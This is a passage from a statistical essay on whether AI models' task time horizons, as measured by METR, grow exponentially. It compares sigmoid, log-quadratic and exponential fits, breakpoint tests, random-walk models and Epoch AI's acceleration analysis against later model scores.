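The choice of threshold may explain much of the disagreement. In March, the odds of success halved between OpenAI's two categories, but in October they fell by a factor of only 1.6, so the success curve had become flatter. If we fit a separate curve to each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are not good estimates, because they extrapolate to tasks much shorter than either category, but they show how the same results can support both a fast trend and a slow one.

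OpenAI's figures are also an imperfect replication, because the company estimated both the human times and the success rates, and the mix of tasks may have changed as employees learned what to hand over to agents. But the pace on real work is close to METR's, which is evidence against the idea that the benchmark trend comes entirely from using artificial tasks.

### What an independent replication needs

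To answer Witkin's criticisms, a replication would need new tasks, chosen by a written rule before any model attempted them and kept private afterwards. People recruited outside METR's network would have to attempt every task, including the longest, and have a good incentive to finish. A different team would run the models and publish its method of analysis in advance.

The closest attempt so far is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models plan research. It uses eight new, unpublished AI research tasks. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same one in every run, writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits. A model's score is its compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result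 divided by the computing time the model needed, so a model with a multiplier of two needed half as much as the expert.

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of frontier models has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% range of 1.7 to 5.0 months. This is close to METR's recent figure, but the match may be a coincidence, because a compute multiplier and a time horizon need not grow at the same rate. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the quality of each model's final result with the expert's, the same runs gave a doubling time of 14.6 months. Their work is good evidence of rapid progress on unpublished tasks, but it cannot confirm METR's doubling time, which is specific to time horizons.

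To test what happens when tasks are less tidy, they also hid the scoring method on four tasks, so models had to work out for themselves whether they were making progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell to 49% of its usual value, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell to 40%. Such similar drops would leave the growth rate almost unchanged, which supports the reply to Witkin about realism. But with only four tasks, the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that the two models' drops might really differ a lot.

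A direct replication of METR's trend would not need many models. Suppose a team tested eight models, released at even intervals over two years, whose time horizons were as scattered around the trend line as those of the six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. If the true doubling time were 3.6 months, the 95% range would run from about 2.9 to 4.9 months, which would rule out the old pace of seven months. The longest horizon would be about 100 times the shortest, so the suite would need tasks ranging from well under an hour to more than a week, and the team would have to time people on all of them.

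The team would also need access to the older models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on TH1.1, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. If a model's weights are downloadable, anyone who keeps a copy can test it again on tasks written years later.

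## Whether the curve is exponential or some other shape

A single doubling time can summarize a trend only if the trend is exponential. On any other curve, the doubling time changes from year to year, so a forecast that holds it constant becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

### The rival curves

In the formulas below, *h* is the time horizon and *t* is the release date.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the doubling time |
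|---|---|---|
| Linear | h = a + b t | Doubles with every doubling of the score |
| Exponential | h = A × 2^(t/D) | Stays at D |
| Sigmoid (logistic) | h = γ / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | Constant at first, then grows without limit as h nears the ceiling γ |
| Log-quadratic | log₂ h = a + b t + c t² | Shrinks steadily if c is positive |
| Hyperbolic | h = A / (t* − t)ⁿ | Shrinks to zero at the date t*, when h becomes infinite |

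The long record rules out the simplest linear and hyperbolic curves. A straight line from GPT-2 (two seconds, February 2019) to o3 (110 minutes, April 2025) gives 73 minutes at GPT-4's release, but GPT-4's measured horizon on METR's first suite was 5.4 minutes. A hyperbola with *n* = 1 gives GPT-4 too short a horizon, about six seconds, and to rise 3,300-fold in 74 months it has to become infinite less than a day after o3's release. Kwa and colleagues fitted linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves to the horizons and found that only the exponential fits well.

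Curves with an extra parameter are much harder to exclude, because each can imitate an exponential as closely as the data require. A log-quadratic curve does so when *c* is near zero, a hyperbola when *n* is large and *t** is far away, and a sigmoid when it is far below its ceiling. If a sigmoid has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher by a factor of

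1 / (1 − p)

A sigmoid falls below the exponential it first follows by 0.15 doublings at a tenth of its ceiling, 0.4 at a quarter, and exactly one at half. In the example of six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, a typical score misses the fitted line by 0.66 doublings, so the bend is hard to see until the sigmoid is near half its ceiling, when only one doubling of growth remains. METR therefore does not fit a logistic curve to its horizons, since with data from only the left side of the curve, tiny changes in the scores produce very different ceilings.

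### Tools for comparing curves

The first check is a plot of the residuals, which for the six models hints at an upward bend because only the second and third models fall below the line. The best-fitting log-quadratic curve has a doubling time that falls from 10 months at GPT-4's release to under three months at Opus 4.5's. But noise alone would produce a bend at least this strong about one time in four. The 95% range for *c* also includes curves that slow down just as sharply, with the doubling time rising from under three months to 14.

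Measuring curvature takes an even longer record than measuring slope. If developers release models at a steady rate, doubling the length of the record divides the standard error of the slope by 2.8 and that of the curvature coefficient *c* by 5.7.

An extra parameter always improves the fit to the data in hand, so analysts use criteria that charge for it. The two most common are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

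AIC = 2k − 2 ln L  
BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve. A lower score is better. Each extra parameter adds two points to the AIC score and ln *n* points to the BIC score, so BIC penalizes extra parameters more than AIC only when there are eight or more data points.

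For the six models, the log-quadratic curve scores better than the exponential by 1.3 points on AIC and 1.5 on BIC, which are negligible differences. With the standard small-sample correction to AIC, the exponential scores better by 27 points. Six data points are too few to choose a curve when the result depends this much on the criterion.

Cross-validation needs no penalty because it tests each curve on data not used to fit it. Nguyen and Fithian compared success curves this way and judged the predictions with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1).

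Their comparison held out task families, but a test of how ability grows over time has to hold out whole models, specifically the newest ones. Every rival curve predicts a held-out model from the middle of the series well, because the curves nearly coincide there. They diverge only when predicting models newer than any used to fit them.

### Errors in minutes or errors in doublings

Least squares can select different curves from the same data depending on whether errors are measured in minutes or in logarithms. Suppose a curve gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 288 minutes when METR measured 320, a miss of 10%. In minutes, that counts about as much as giving the first GPT-4 a horizon of 35 minutes when METR measured 3.5. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. In logarithms, a miss by a factor of two counts the same for any model.

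An exponential curve fitted to the six models has a doubling time of 4.7 months when fitted in minutes and 4.5 months when fitted in logarithms, so the choice makes little difference. But it does determine whether a sigmoid fits better than an exponential. In minutes, the best sigmoid has a ceiling of about seven hours, and its AIC is better than the exponential's by about six points. In logarithms, any ceiling makes the fit worse, and the exponential's AIC is better by two points.

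The sigmoid fitted to horizons in minutes also puts the first GPT-4's horizon at about three seconds. That is too low by six doublings but by only 3.5 minutes, so the error barely affects the fit. In effect, the curve's three parameters are fitted to only the four models from 2025, so it passes close to all of them.

METR's error bars show that curves should be fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon, not to the horizon in minutes. For both the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the error bars extend roughly a factor of two in each direction, so they are about the same size in doublings but differ by a factor of about 100 in minutes. Least squares assumes errors of equal size, which is approximately true for the logarithms and not at all true for the minutes. Information criteria cannot correct for choosing the wrong scale, because they take the error model as given.

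### A sigmoid with a ceiling of about 200 minutes

The best-known argument against the exponential depends on this choice. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by least squares in minutes. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date of 9 February 2026. METR had found no sign of a slowdown, but Ge and colleagues concluded that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

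The sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27 square minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because they fitted their curve to minimize this error, while METR fitted its line on a logarithmic scale. A 71-minute miss on one model would account for the exponential's entire error. The sigmoid typically misses by only about five minutes, but METR's 95% range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so the sigmoid is probably fitting noise in the scores.

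Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On the TH1 suite they used, o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 scored 109 minutes in July. The curve was therefore at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts the ceiling at roughly 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had passed that ceiling before the paper came out. METR added the model's score of 289 minutes on the same suite to its page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but the paper's 15 models do not include it. One score with a range of 110 to 1,268 minutes would not have refuted the curve. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 12 hours on TH1.1 came much closer to refuting it. The change of suite raised the scores of 2025 models by at most 55%. Raising the ceiling by that much would put it at about 310 minutes, which is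 still below the bottom of Opus 4.6's range, 318 minutes. By November 2026, METR's updated chart showed recent models at about a working week, or 12 times the original ceiling.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks this fit first in a list of plateaus that forecasters announced too early. Second are yearly energy forecasts that solar power's growth would level off, and third are United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilize. The list is selective, because it contains only trends that continued. The same essay also describes the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

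Ge and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on the single sigmoid and resembles the story of the airspeed record. They suggest that METR's trend is a product of separate technologies, each with its own S-curve. Language models improved first through more data and larger size, and then, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, through training to reason step by step before answering. Their formula is

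h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where *base* and *reasoning* are sigmoids in the release date, and the reasoning term is zero for models without such training. A new technology can then lift the product just as the old one levels off, and exponential growth continues only for as long as breakthroughs do.

They also prove that if *k* technologies have equally steep sigmoids at evenly spaced dates, the product of those sigmoids first grows *k* times as fast as one technology alone. It loses one *k*th of that initial speed each time a technology saturates, so on a log scale the curve bends downwards long before the final plateau. METR's data show no such bend and, if anything, bend upwards. The fitted version avoids this problem because its reasoning sigmoid can be steeper than its base sigmoid.

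In that fitted version, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, but reasoning would not reach its own until 6 June 2026, four months after the paper's date. Because that second inflection point lies beyond the last data point, it is an assumption of the formula rather than a finding from the data. The model's forecast also stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so there was very little difference between the two that anyone could have checked at the time. Both forecasts turned out too low. At METR's old pace of one doubling every seven months, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour grows to only about five hours by July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had already scored 12 hours in February.

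The specific forecasts failed, but the idea of stacked technologies remains reasonable. Ge and colleagues present their work as a plausible alternative, not a rebuttal. They leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come, a question we cannot answer by fitting curves to past horizons.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, argues for uncertainty more carefully. It avoids the problem of minutes and logarithms by fitting everything in one step, directly to the AIs' successes and failures on the TH1.1 tasks. In the statistical model, each task has a difficulty, which depends on the logarithm of the time humans take to do it, plus a random deviation, and each AI has an ability. Ability follows one of four curves over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law, or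 an S-curve with a ceiling.

Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so the straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. The line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The author warns that this interval is probably too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

To compare the four curves, the author estimated how well each predicts observations left out of the fit by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives them. The totals differ by at most about six points, and the author concludes that the four shapes fit equally well. A fifth shape, in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, did about as well. The estimate of that date barely moved from the author's starting assumption, so the data contain almost no information about it.

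The forecasts differ far more than the fits do:

| Ability over time | One-month horizon (95% range) | 125-year horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
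| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic reach the first threshold ten months apart and the second 31 months apart. (The month in this table appears to be a calendar month of about 720 hours. The straight line would reach METR's working month of 167 hours about nine months earlier.) Each credible interval assumes that its own curve is right, so none includes the uncertainty about the curve's shape. Quoting only the first row would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty about the 2030s.

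METR staff replied that the record goes back to 2019, and guessed that the straight line and a power law that bends slightly upwards would fit the whole period best. The author then added the older models. The four curves still fitted about equally well, with totals at most about three points apart, but all of them fitted poorly at a visible kink around mid-2024. A curve with a breakpoint there might fit better than any smooth curve.

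The power law can fit growth either faster or slower than exponential, and its fitted exponent did not support slower growth. The data up to early 2026 therefore contained no visible slowdown, but they do not exclude the S-curve, which can look straight until shortly before it levels off.

The reanalysis also concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that the hard ones lower the average success rate. METR's staff disputed this because their success curve is fitted to all tasks of each length, easy and hard, and so already reflects much of that variation. The reanalysis's author withdrew part of the explanation. A METR statistician's own Bayesian analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in experts' time estimates as real differences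 in difficulty. The dispute matters little for the shape of the curve, since it is mostly about whether the horizons are all too long by a similar factor. Using the shorter 80% horizons delays the one-month date by 20 months on the straight line and by 11 on the quadratic.

### How the curves did on later models

The next table fits four curves to the six models released up to November 2025 and extends them to two later dates.

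| Curve | Fitted in | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | minutes | 4.1 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Sigmoid | minutes | 6.1 hours | 7 hours |
| Exponential | logarithms | 7.5 hours | 26 hours |
| Log-quadratic | logarithms | 13 hours | 130 hours |
| Measured | | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | about 40 hours |

The last figure is the working week that Faisal reports for models such as GPT-6 Astra on METR's newer suite, dated approximately to October. In February, the range for Opus 4.6 excluded only the linear curve. By autumn, the sigmoid had also failed, with a forecast 2.5 doublings too low. The exponential forecast was 0.6 doublings too low, which is less than the noise in a typical score.

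The log-quadratic curve was 1.7 doublings too high, but that doesn't refute it, because the standard error of its October forecast is about 1.8 doublings, twice that of the exponential. The error is this large because the curvature is so poorly known. Later models can quickly exceed a predicted ceiling that is too low, but it takes years to confirm or rule out a mild acceleration.

An exponential forecast can also be wrong because its doubling time is wrong, as METR's first forecast shows. The two right-hand columns below start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 60 minutes in February 2025, the newest score when METR published its trend in March. The first uses the long-run doubling time of seven months, and the second uses the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues give for 2024 models.

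| Model | Measured | At 7 months per doubling | At 143 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 1.7 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, autumn 2026 | about 40 hours | 7 hours | 18 hours |

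Every later model beat the forecast based on a seven-month doubling time, and the gap grew from 0.8 doublings to 2.5. If the only problem had been an unluckily low score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gap would have stayed about the same size. A growing gap is what we would expect if the forecast's slope were too shallow.

Kwa and colleagues had noted that o3 was already significantly above the long-run trend (*p* = 0.006). In their main forecast, models would reach a one-month horizon (167 hours) in mid-2028 at the earliest, although at the pace of 2024 and 2025 they would reach it in 2027 or even late 2026. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes only 2.1 doublings. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, models would reach 167 hours around the end of 2027, before the main forecast's earliest date.

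METR also relied on the trend in its late 2025 safety evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It checked that the model fitted the historical trend, then extended the trend by six months to put an upper bound on what OpenAI might build in that time. At seven months per doubling, six months of progress multiplies the score by 1.8. Less than three months later, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 4.2 times as high as Codex-Max, although on a different task suite. An upper bound therefore needs a generous margin for both noise and faster progress, even over six months.

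In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40, the length of the working week marked on METR's updated chart. The pace of 2019 to 2025 would have led to a little under 20 hours, and she went slightly higher because the pace might have increased. Her forecast was still too low because she gave too much weight to the old slope. In March she raised it to more than 100 hours, which looks too high with less than a month of the year left. She may have given too much weight to one noisy point.

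### Exponential so far and exponential from here on

There is good evidence that horizons grew by a roughly constant or increasing factor each year from 2019 to 2026. Every forecast of an early plateau that can be checked against later scores was too low.

The data cannot show whether growth will stay exponential, because they can only rule out ceilings that are too low. With the best score at 40 hours, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 160 hours would so far be only 0.4 doublings below the exponential it resembles, a gap too small to detect in METR's scores. It would have only two doublings left, or about seven months of growth at the recent pace. Each new record raises the lowest possible ceiling, but a ceiling a few times higher than the latest score always remains compatible with the data.

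Forecasts beyond the next few doublings depend on what drives the growth. Kwa and colleagues list several influences that could change the slope. The computing power used to train the leading models grew at least 10,000-fold after GPT-2, and an increase that large may not be possible again within five years. Training models to act as agents may have been a one-time gain. Automating AI research would speed up progress. They also note that if an AI could complete tasks of any length that experts can, its time horizon would be infinite, so the curve would have to become steeper than any exponential before then.

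*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the release of TH1.1, predicts more specifically that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent tenfold yearly growth to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error from rewards. Spending on this training can grow much faster than a developer's total computing budget only while it is a small share of that budget. This is a good reason to expect a slowdown at some point, but none had appeared by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues still estimated tenfold growth per year.

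For anyone who doubts all such explanations, Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process of unknown cause will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has run for *a* years, the chance that it ends within the next *s* years is

s / (a + s)

The chance that the trend ends within the next two years depends on which trend we mean. Steady growth since 2019 is seven years old, which gives a chance of 2/9, or 22%. The faster pace dates only from about 2024, and if we count it as two years old, the same rule gives a 50% chance.

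## How to tell a change of pace from a temporary deviation

A new model can score well above the trend line for several reasons. Measurement noise may have inflated the score, in which case the old line is still the best guide to the next model. The model may reflect a real jump that its successors keep, which raises all later scores but doesn't change the doubling time. Or progress may have sped up, so that later models score further and further above the old line.

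### Why one model says little

The line through the six models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 predicts a horizon of 7.5 hours for a model released in February 2026, and METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. To judge that gap, we need the typical error of a forecast for one new model, which combines the scatter of single scores with the uncertainty of the line:

SE(new score) = σ × √( 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / (n s²) )

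Here *x* is the new model's release date, σ is the scatter around the line, *n* is the number of models, and *x̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of their release dates. Opus 4.6 came out 15 months after the average date, which gives a standard error of 0.8 doublings and a 95% range of 2.2 doublings in each direction. Any METR measurement from about 1.6 to 35 hours would have been consistent with the line.

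The speed-up is also less visible at the 80% success threshold. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that on METR's chart for that threshold, Opus 4.6 lies almost on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's o3 was a stronger case. Kwa and colleagues found it significantly above the long-run trend, with *p* = 0.006. If the old trend had continued with its usual scatter, a score that unusual would turn up about six times in a thousand. The evidence is weaker if someone checks every model and reports only the most unusual one, because among 12 models on an unbroken trend, at least one would reach *p* = 0.006 about 7% of the time. We also can't tell from one score whether the trend has jumped or become steeper, even if the score is certainly too high for the old trend.

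### Runs of residuals and autocorrelation

Several models in a row on the same side of a trend line are stronger evidence of a change of pace than one model far from it. If the line is right and the errors are independent, each model is equally likely to land above or below it, so the chance of five in a row landing above is 1 in 32. All five later models landed above METR's March 2025 forecast, which assumed a seven-month doubling time. But that forecast started from the single score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an error in that score would shift the whole line. The widening gap between the forecast and the later scores is therefore better evidence than the run itself.

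Least squares makes the residuals from a line fitted to all the points add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. A speed-up in the middle of the record instead leaves a run of points above the line, then a run below it, then another above.

Statisticians measure this tendency by the autocorrelation of the residuals, which is the correlation between each residual and the next:

r₁ = Σ eᵢ eᵢ₊₁ / Σ eᵢ²

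A correlation near zero between successive residuals means that one model's residual doesn't help predict the next one's. A positive correlation means that scores above the trend tend to follow other scores above the trend. There is good reason to expect a positive correlation in AI, because a developer often builds several models on the same base, rivals copy successful training methods within months, and models of similar ability depend on the same few tasks for their scores.

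Positive autocorrelation makes a trend look more certain than it is. In a long series where the correlation falls off as ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, the true standard error of the slope is larger than the usual one by a factor of

√( (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) )

which is 1.7 when ρ is 0.5. A test that ignores this will report a change of slope in about 26% of unbroken trends instead of the intended 5%.

For the six models, *r*₁ is −0.2. With so few points, chance alone could produce values from about −0.8 to 0.8, so we cannot tell from this estimate whether we need the correction.

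### Errors that fade and shocks that last

Suppose horizons double every six months and a model scores one doubling above the trend line. If the excess is only measurement error, the next model should fall back to the line. If it comes from a better training method that everyone keeps using, all later models should also score one doubling above the line, and every forecast date moves six months earlier.

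Two equations describe the difference:

Noise around a fixed line: yₜ = a + b t + eₜ

Random walk with drift: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + εₜ

In both, *y* is the logarithm of the score. In the random walk, μ is the drift, or average gain per step, and εₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Each new score starts from the last one, so shocks accumulate and the scores have no fixed trend line to return to.

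Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, treated the falling costs of 53 technologies as random walks with drift. They repeatedly made forecasts from an early part of each record and compared them with what happened next. The errors grew with time in about the way the model implies, and after rescaling, the errors for very different technologies followed the same distribution. In the simplest version, where successive shocks are independent, the variance of a forecast τ steps ahead is

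K² × ( τ + τ²/m )

where *m* is the number of past steps used to estimate the drift. The τ in the bracket comes from the new shocks that accumulate before the forecast date. The τ²/*m* comes from the error in the estimated drift, which has a variance of *K*²/*m* and grows in proportion to the distance. Farmer and Lafond also allow for correlated shocks, and positive correlation widens the errors further.

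The example in the table uses nine scores at six-month intervals, so *m* is 8, and a typical noise or shock of half a doubling. The table gives the 95% range of the forecast error, as a factor in either direction.

| Forecast distance | Noise around a fixed line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1 year | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 years | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 4 years | 3.6 | 15 |

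The two models predict the next score almost equally well. Four years out, the random walk's forecast is uncertain by nearly four doublings in each direction, or about two years of progress.

The best estimate of a random walk's drift uses only the first and last scores, and its standard error depends on how much time the record covers. Testing twice as many models over the same period would shrink the standard error of a fixed line's slope by 29%, but would barely shrink that of a random walk's drift.

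With enough data, we could distinguish noise around a line from a random walk by measuring the correlation between neighbouring changes in score. Noise around a line gives a correlation of −0.5, because an unusually high score enlarges the rise before it and reduces the rise after it. A pure random walk gives a correlation of zero. METR's chart almost certainly mixes both, since the effects of real inventions carry over to the next model while measurement errors don't. However, it has too few evenly spaced models to show the proportions.

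A random walk with constant drift can look as if its pace has changed. In the example above, where the drift is one doubling per step, growth in one two-year period is at least twice as fast as in the neighbouring one about 7% of the time.

A temporary change of pace also has lasting effects. *METR Time Horizons* expects the fast growth since 2024 to end in 2026 or 2027. It calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times longer than they would have been at the old pace. If the old pace then returned, the new line would run parallel to the old one, about two years ahead. A chart that ended soon afterwards would clearly show the jump but barely show the return to the old slope.

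### What a breakpoint test does

The simplest breakpoint test compares a straight line with a line that can bend once, at date *T*:

y = a + b t + c × max(0, t − T)

Before *T*, the slope is *b*, and afterwards it is *b* + *c*. The test asks whether the bend reduces the squared residuals by more than an extra parameter normally would:

F = (RSS₁ − RSS₂) / ( RSS₂ / (n − 3) )

RSS₁ is the sum of squared residuals for the straight line, and RSS₂ is the same sum for the bent line. A large *F* is evidence for the bend. The standard probabilities for *F* assume that the errors are independent and that the date of the bend was chosen before anyone looked at the scores.

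People often choose the date of a break because the chart seems to bend there. Every noisy series has some date at which a bend fits best, even if the trend never changed, so this search finds false breaks. In a long series with independent noise, trying every date in the middle 70% of the record finds a break significant at the 5% level up to 19% of the time when the trend is unbroken. To bring that rate back to 5%, the change of slope has to exceed about 2.5 standard errors instead of two. Allowing a sudden jump at the break as well makes false breaks even more likely.

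We can apply the test to eight models by adding GPT-2 (two seconds, February 2019) and GPT-3.5 (30 seconds, March 2022) to the six from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The two added models have scores only from METR's first suite, TH1, while the other six have scores from both suites.

| | Six newer models on TH1 | Six newer models on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time before January 2024 | 7.0 months | 8.0 months |
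| Doubling time after January 2024 | 4.7 months | 3.6 months |
| *F* | 3.6 | 24 |
| Probability without a break, date fixed in advance | 12% | 0.4% |
| Probability after allowing for a search | about 30% | about 2.5% |

There is still good evidence of a break on TH1.1 after correcting for having searched for one, but not on TH1 with the same models. Much of this difference comes from the two versions of GPT-4, which have nearly equal horizons on TH1.1, so progress seems to stall in 2023 and then speed up.

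The date of the break is also uncertain. On TH1.1, a break at any date between November 2023 and June 2024 fits about equally well, because none of the eight models came out between GPT-4's November 2023 version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

These probabilities also hold only if deviations fade. If lasting shocks of about three quarters of a doubling occurred every six months, a change as large as the one on TH1.1 would not be unusual for a random walk with constant drift.

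### Simulating trends without a break

The remedy for all these problems is to find out how often the same analysis would report a break when there is none. It takes five steps:

1. Fit one straight line to the real scores, search for the best break and record how much it improves the fit.
2. Create artificial scores at the real release dates by adding noise to the straight line. The noise should include errors shared by models of similar age and lasting shocks, as well as independent scatter.
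3. If the real chart shows only record-setters, simulate every model and then keep only the records.
4. Search each artificial series for its best break, under the same rules as the real one.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and count the series whose break is at least as strong as the real one.

If 300 of the 10,000 unbroken series show such a break, the probability of a false alarm is 3%. That probability depends on the noise assumed in step 2, and nobody knows how large the lasting shocks are, so an analyst should report it for several shock sizes. If a modest increase in *K* raises the probability from 3% to 20%, the chart alone cannot establish the break.

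The same program can also estimate the risk of missing a real change. The analyst adds a break of a given size to the artificial trends and counts how often the search finds it. If the search usually misses breaks of that size in records as short as the real one, then finding no break in the real record is little evidence against a change of that size.

### Epoch AI's test of the 2024 acceleration

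Epoch AI published the most thorough public test of a change of pace in April 2026. The test compares curves by how well they predict the capabilities of later models. It uses four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Choosing which models form the frontier can itself create a bend, so Epoch AI prepared each measure in four ways:

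- **Record-setters:** only models that scored strictly higher than every earlier one.
- **Named releases:** the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- **Daily maximum:** the best score so far on every day, which stays flat between records.
- **Daily interpolation:** the same, but with a straight line between records.

The last version addresses an artefact that can arise when developers release models more often. A chart with one point per release then gives the recent period more weight, which can look like faster progress.

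Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series. For METR's series, *y* in the formulas is the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially.

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + b t |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a break |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t (b + c ln t) |
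| Quadratic | y = a + b t + c t² |
| Power law | y = a + b (t + t₀)ᵖ |
| Exponential | y = a + b e^(c t) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) |

Epoch AI used BIC, which penalizes extra parameters, only to decide whether the piecewise curve should have a break. It ranked the eight curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which fits each curve to the early models, measures its errors on later ones, then adds one observation and repeats. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the error over the following six months. Epoch AI also checked predictions for the next point and for three, nine and twelve months.

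Epoch AI checked whether the top-ranked curve depended on a few data points by dropping single models, or blocks of 10% of the days, and ranking the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep as other models'. Several curves that bend upwards smoothly also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data.

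WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting best. Models taking it get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasized. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real break.

Testing on later models protects against false breaks much better than checking the quality of the fit, because a bend that merely follows noise usually predicts badly. The reasoning split also has an independent rationale, since it separates models by how developers trained them instead of searching for the best date. The protection is still limited, because the time from January 2024, when the test windows for METR's data begin, to April 2026 contains only four separate six-month periods. The windows therefore overlap heavily, and one unusual year affects many of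 them.

The piecewise curve is more likely to show a false break in the daily series. With 20 independent scores, BIC adds a break to roughly one unbroken trend in ten. Spreading the same 20 records over 1,000 days increases the apparent evidence about 50-fold with no new measurements, while BIC's penalty grows only from 6 to 14 points. This doesn't affect Epoch AI's main conclusion, which also holds in the series with one point per model.

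The three measures that agree are not independent, because they test many of the same models and the ECI also draws on mathematics benchmarks. Their agreement makes a fluke in one benchmark an unlikely explanation, but something could still have affected all the mathematics and programming tests at once.

A Bayesian refit of METR's data, which also accounts for errors in the human task times, gives a more cautious result. It puts the break in early 2024 and estimates that the slope afterwards is almost eight times as steep as before. The combination of the broken and straight trends that predicts best gives the broken trend 64% of the weight, and the two fit almost equally well. An eightfold change in the pace of AI progress is implausible. The estimate is probably so high because there are too few models from 2023 to estimate the earlier slope well.

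The best additional evidence comes from models released after the break was identified. The first hint of a faster pace was based on six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months, they would have reached about 15 hours by October 2026, but METR's newer suite shows about 40. The faster pace has lasted too long to be a run of lucky scores, though its starting date and exact size remain uncertain.

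### When the frontier bends but its parts do not

A total can grow faster even when the growth rate of each part stays the same. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the example of AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

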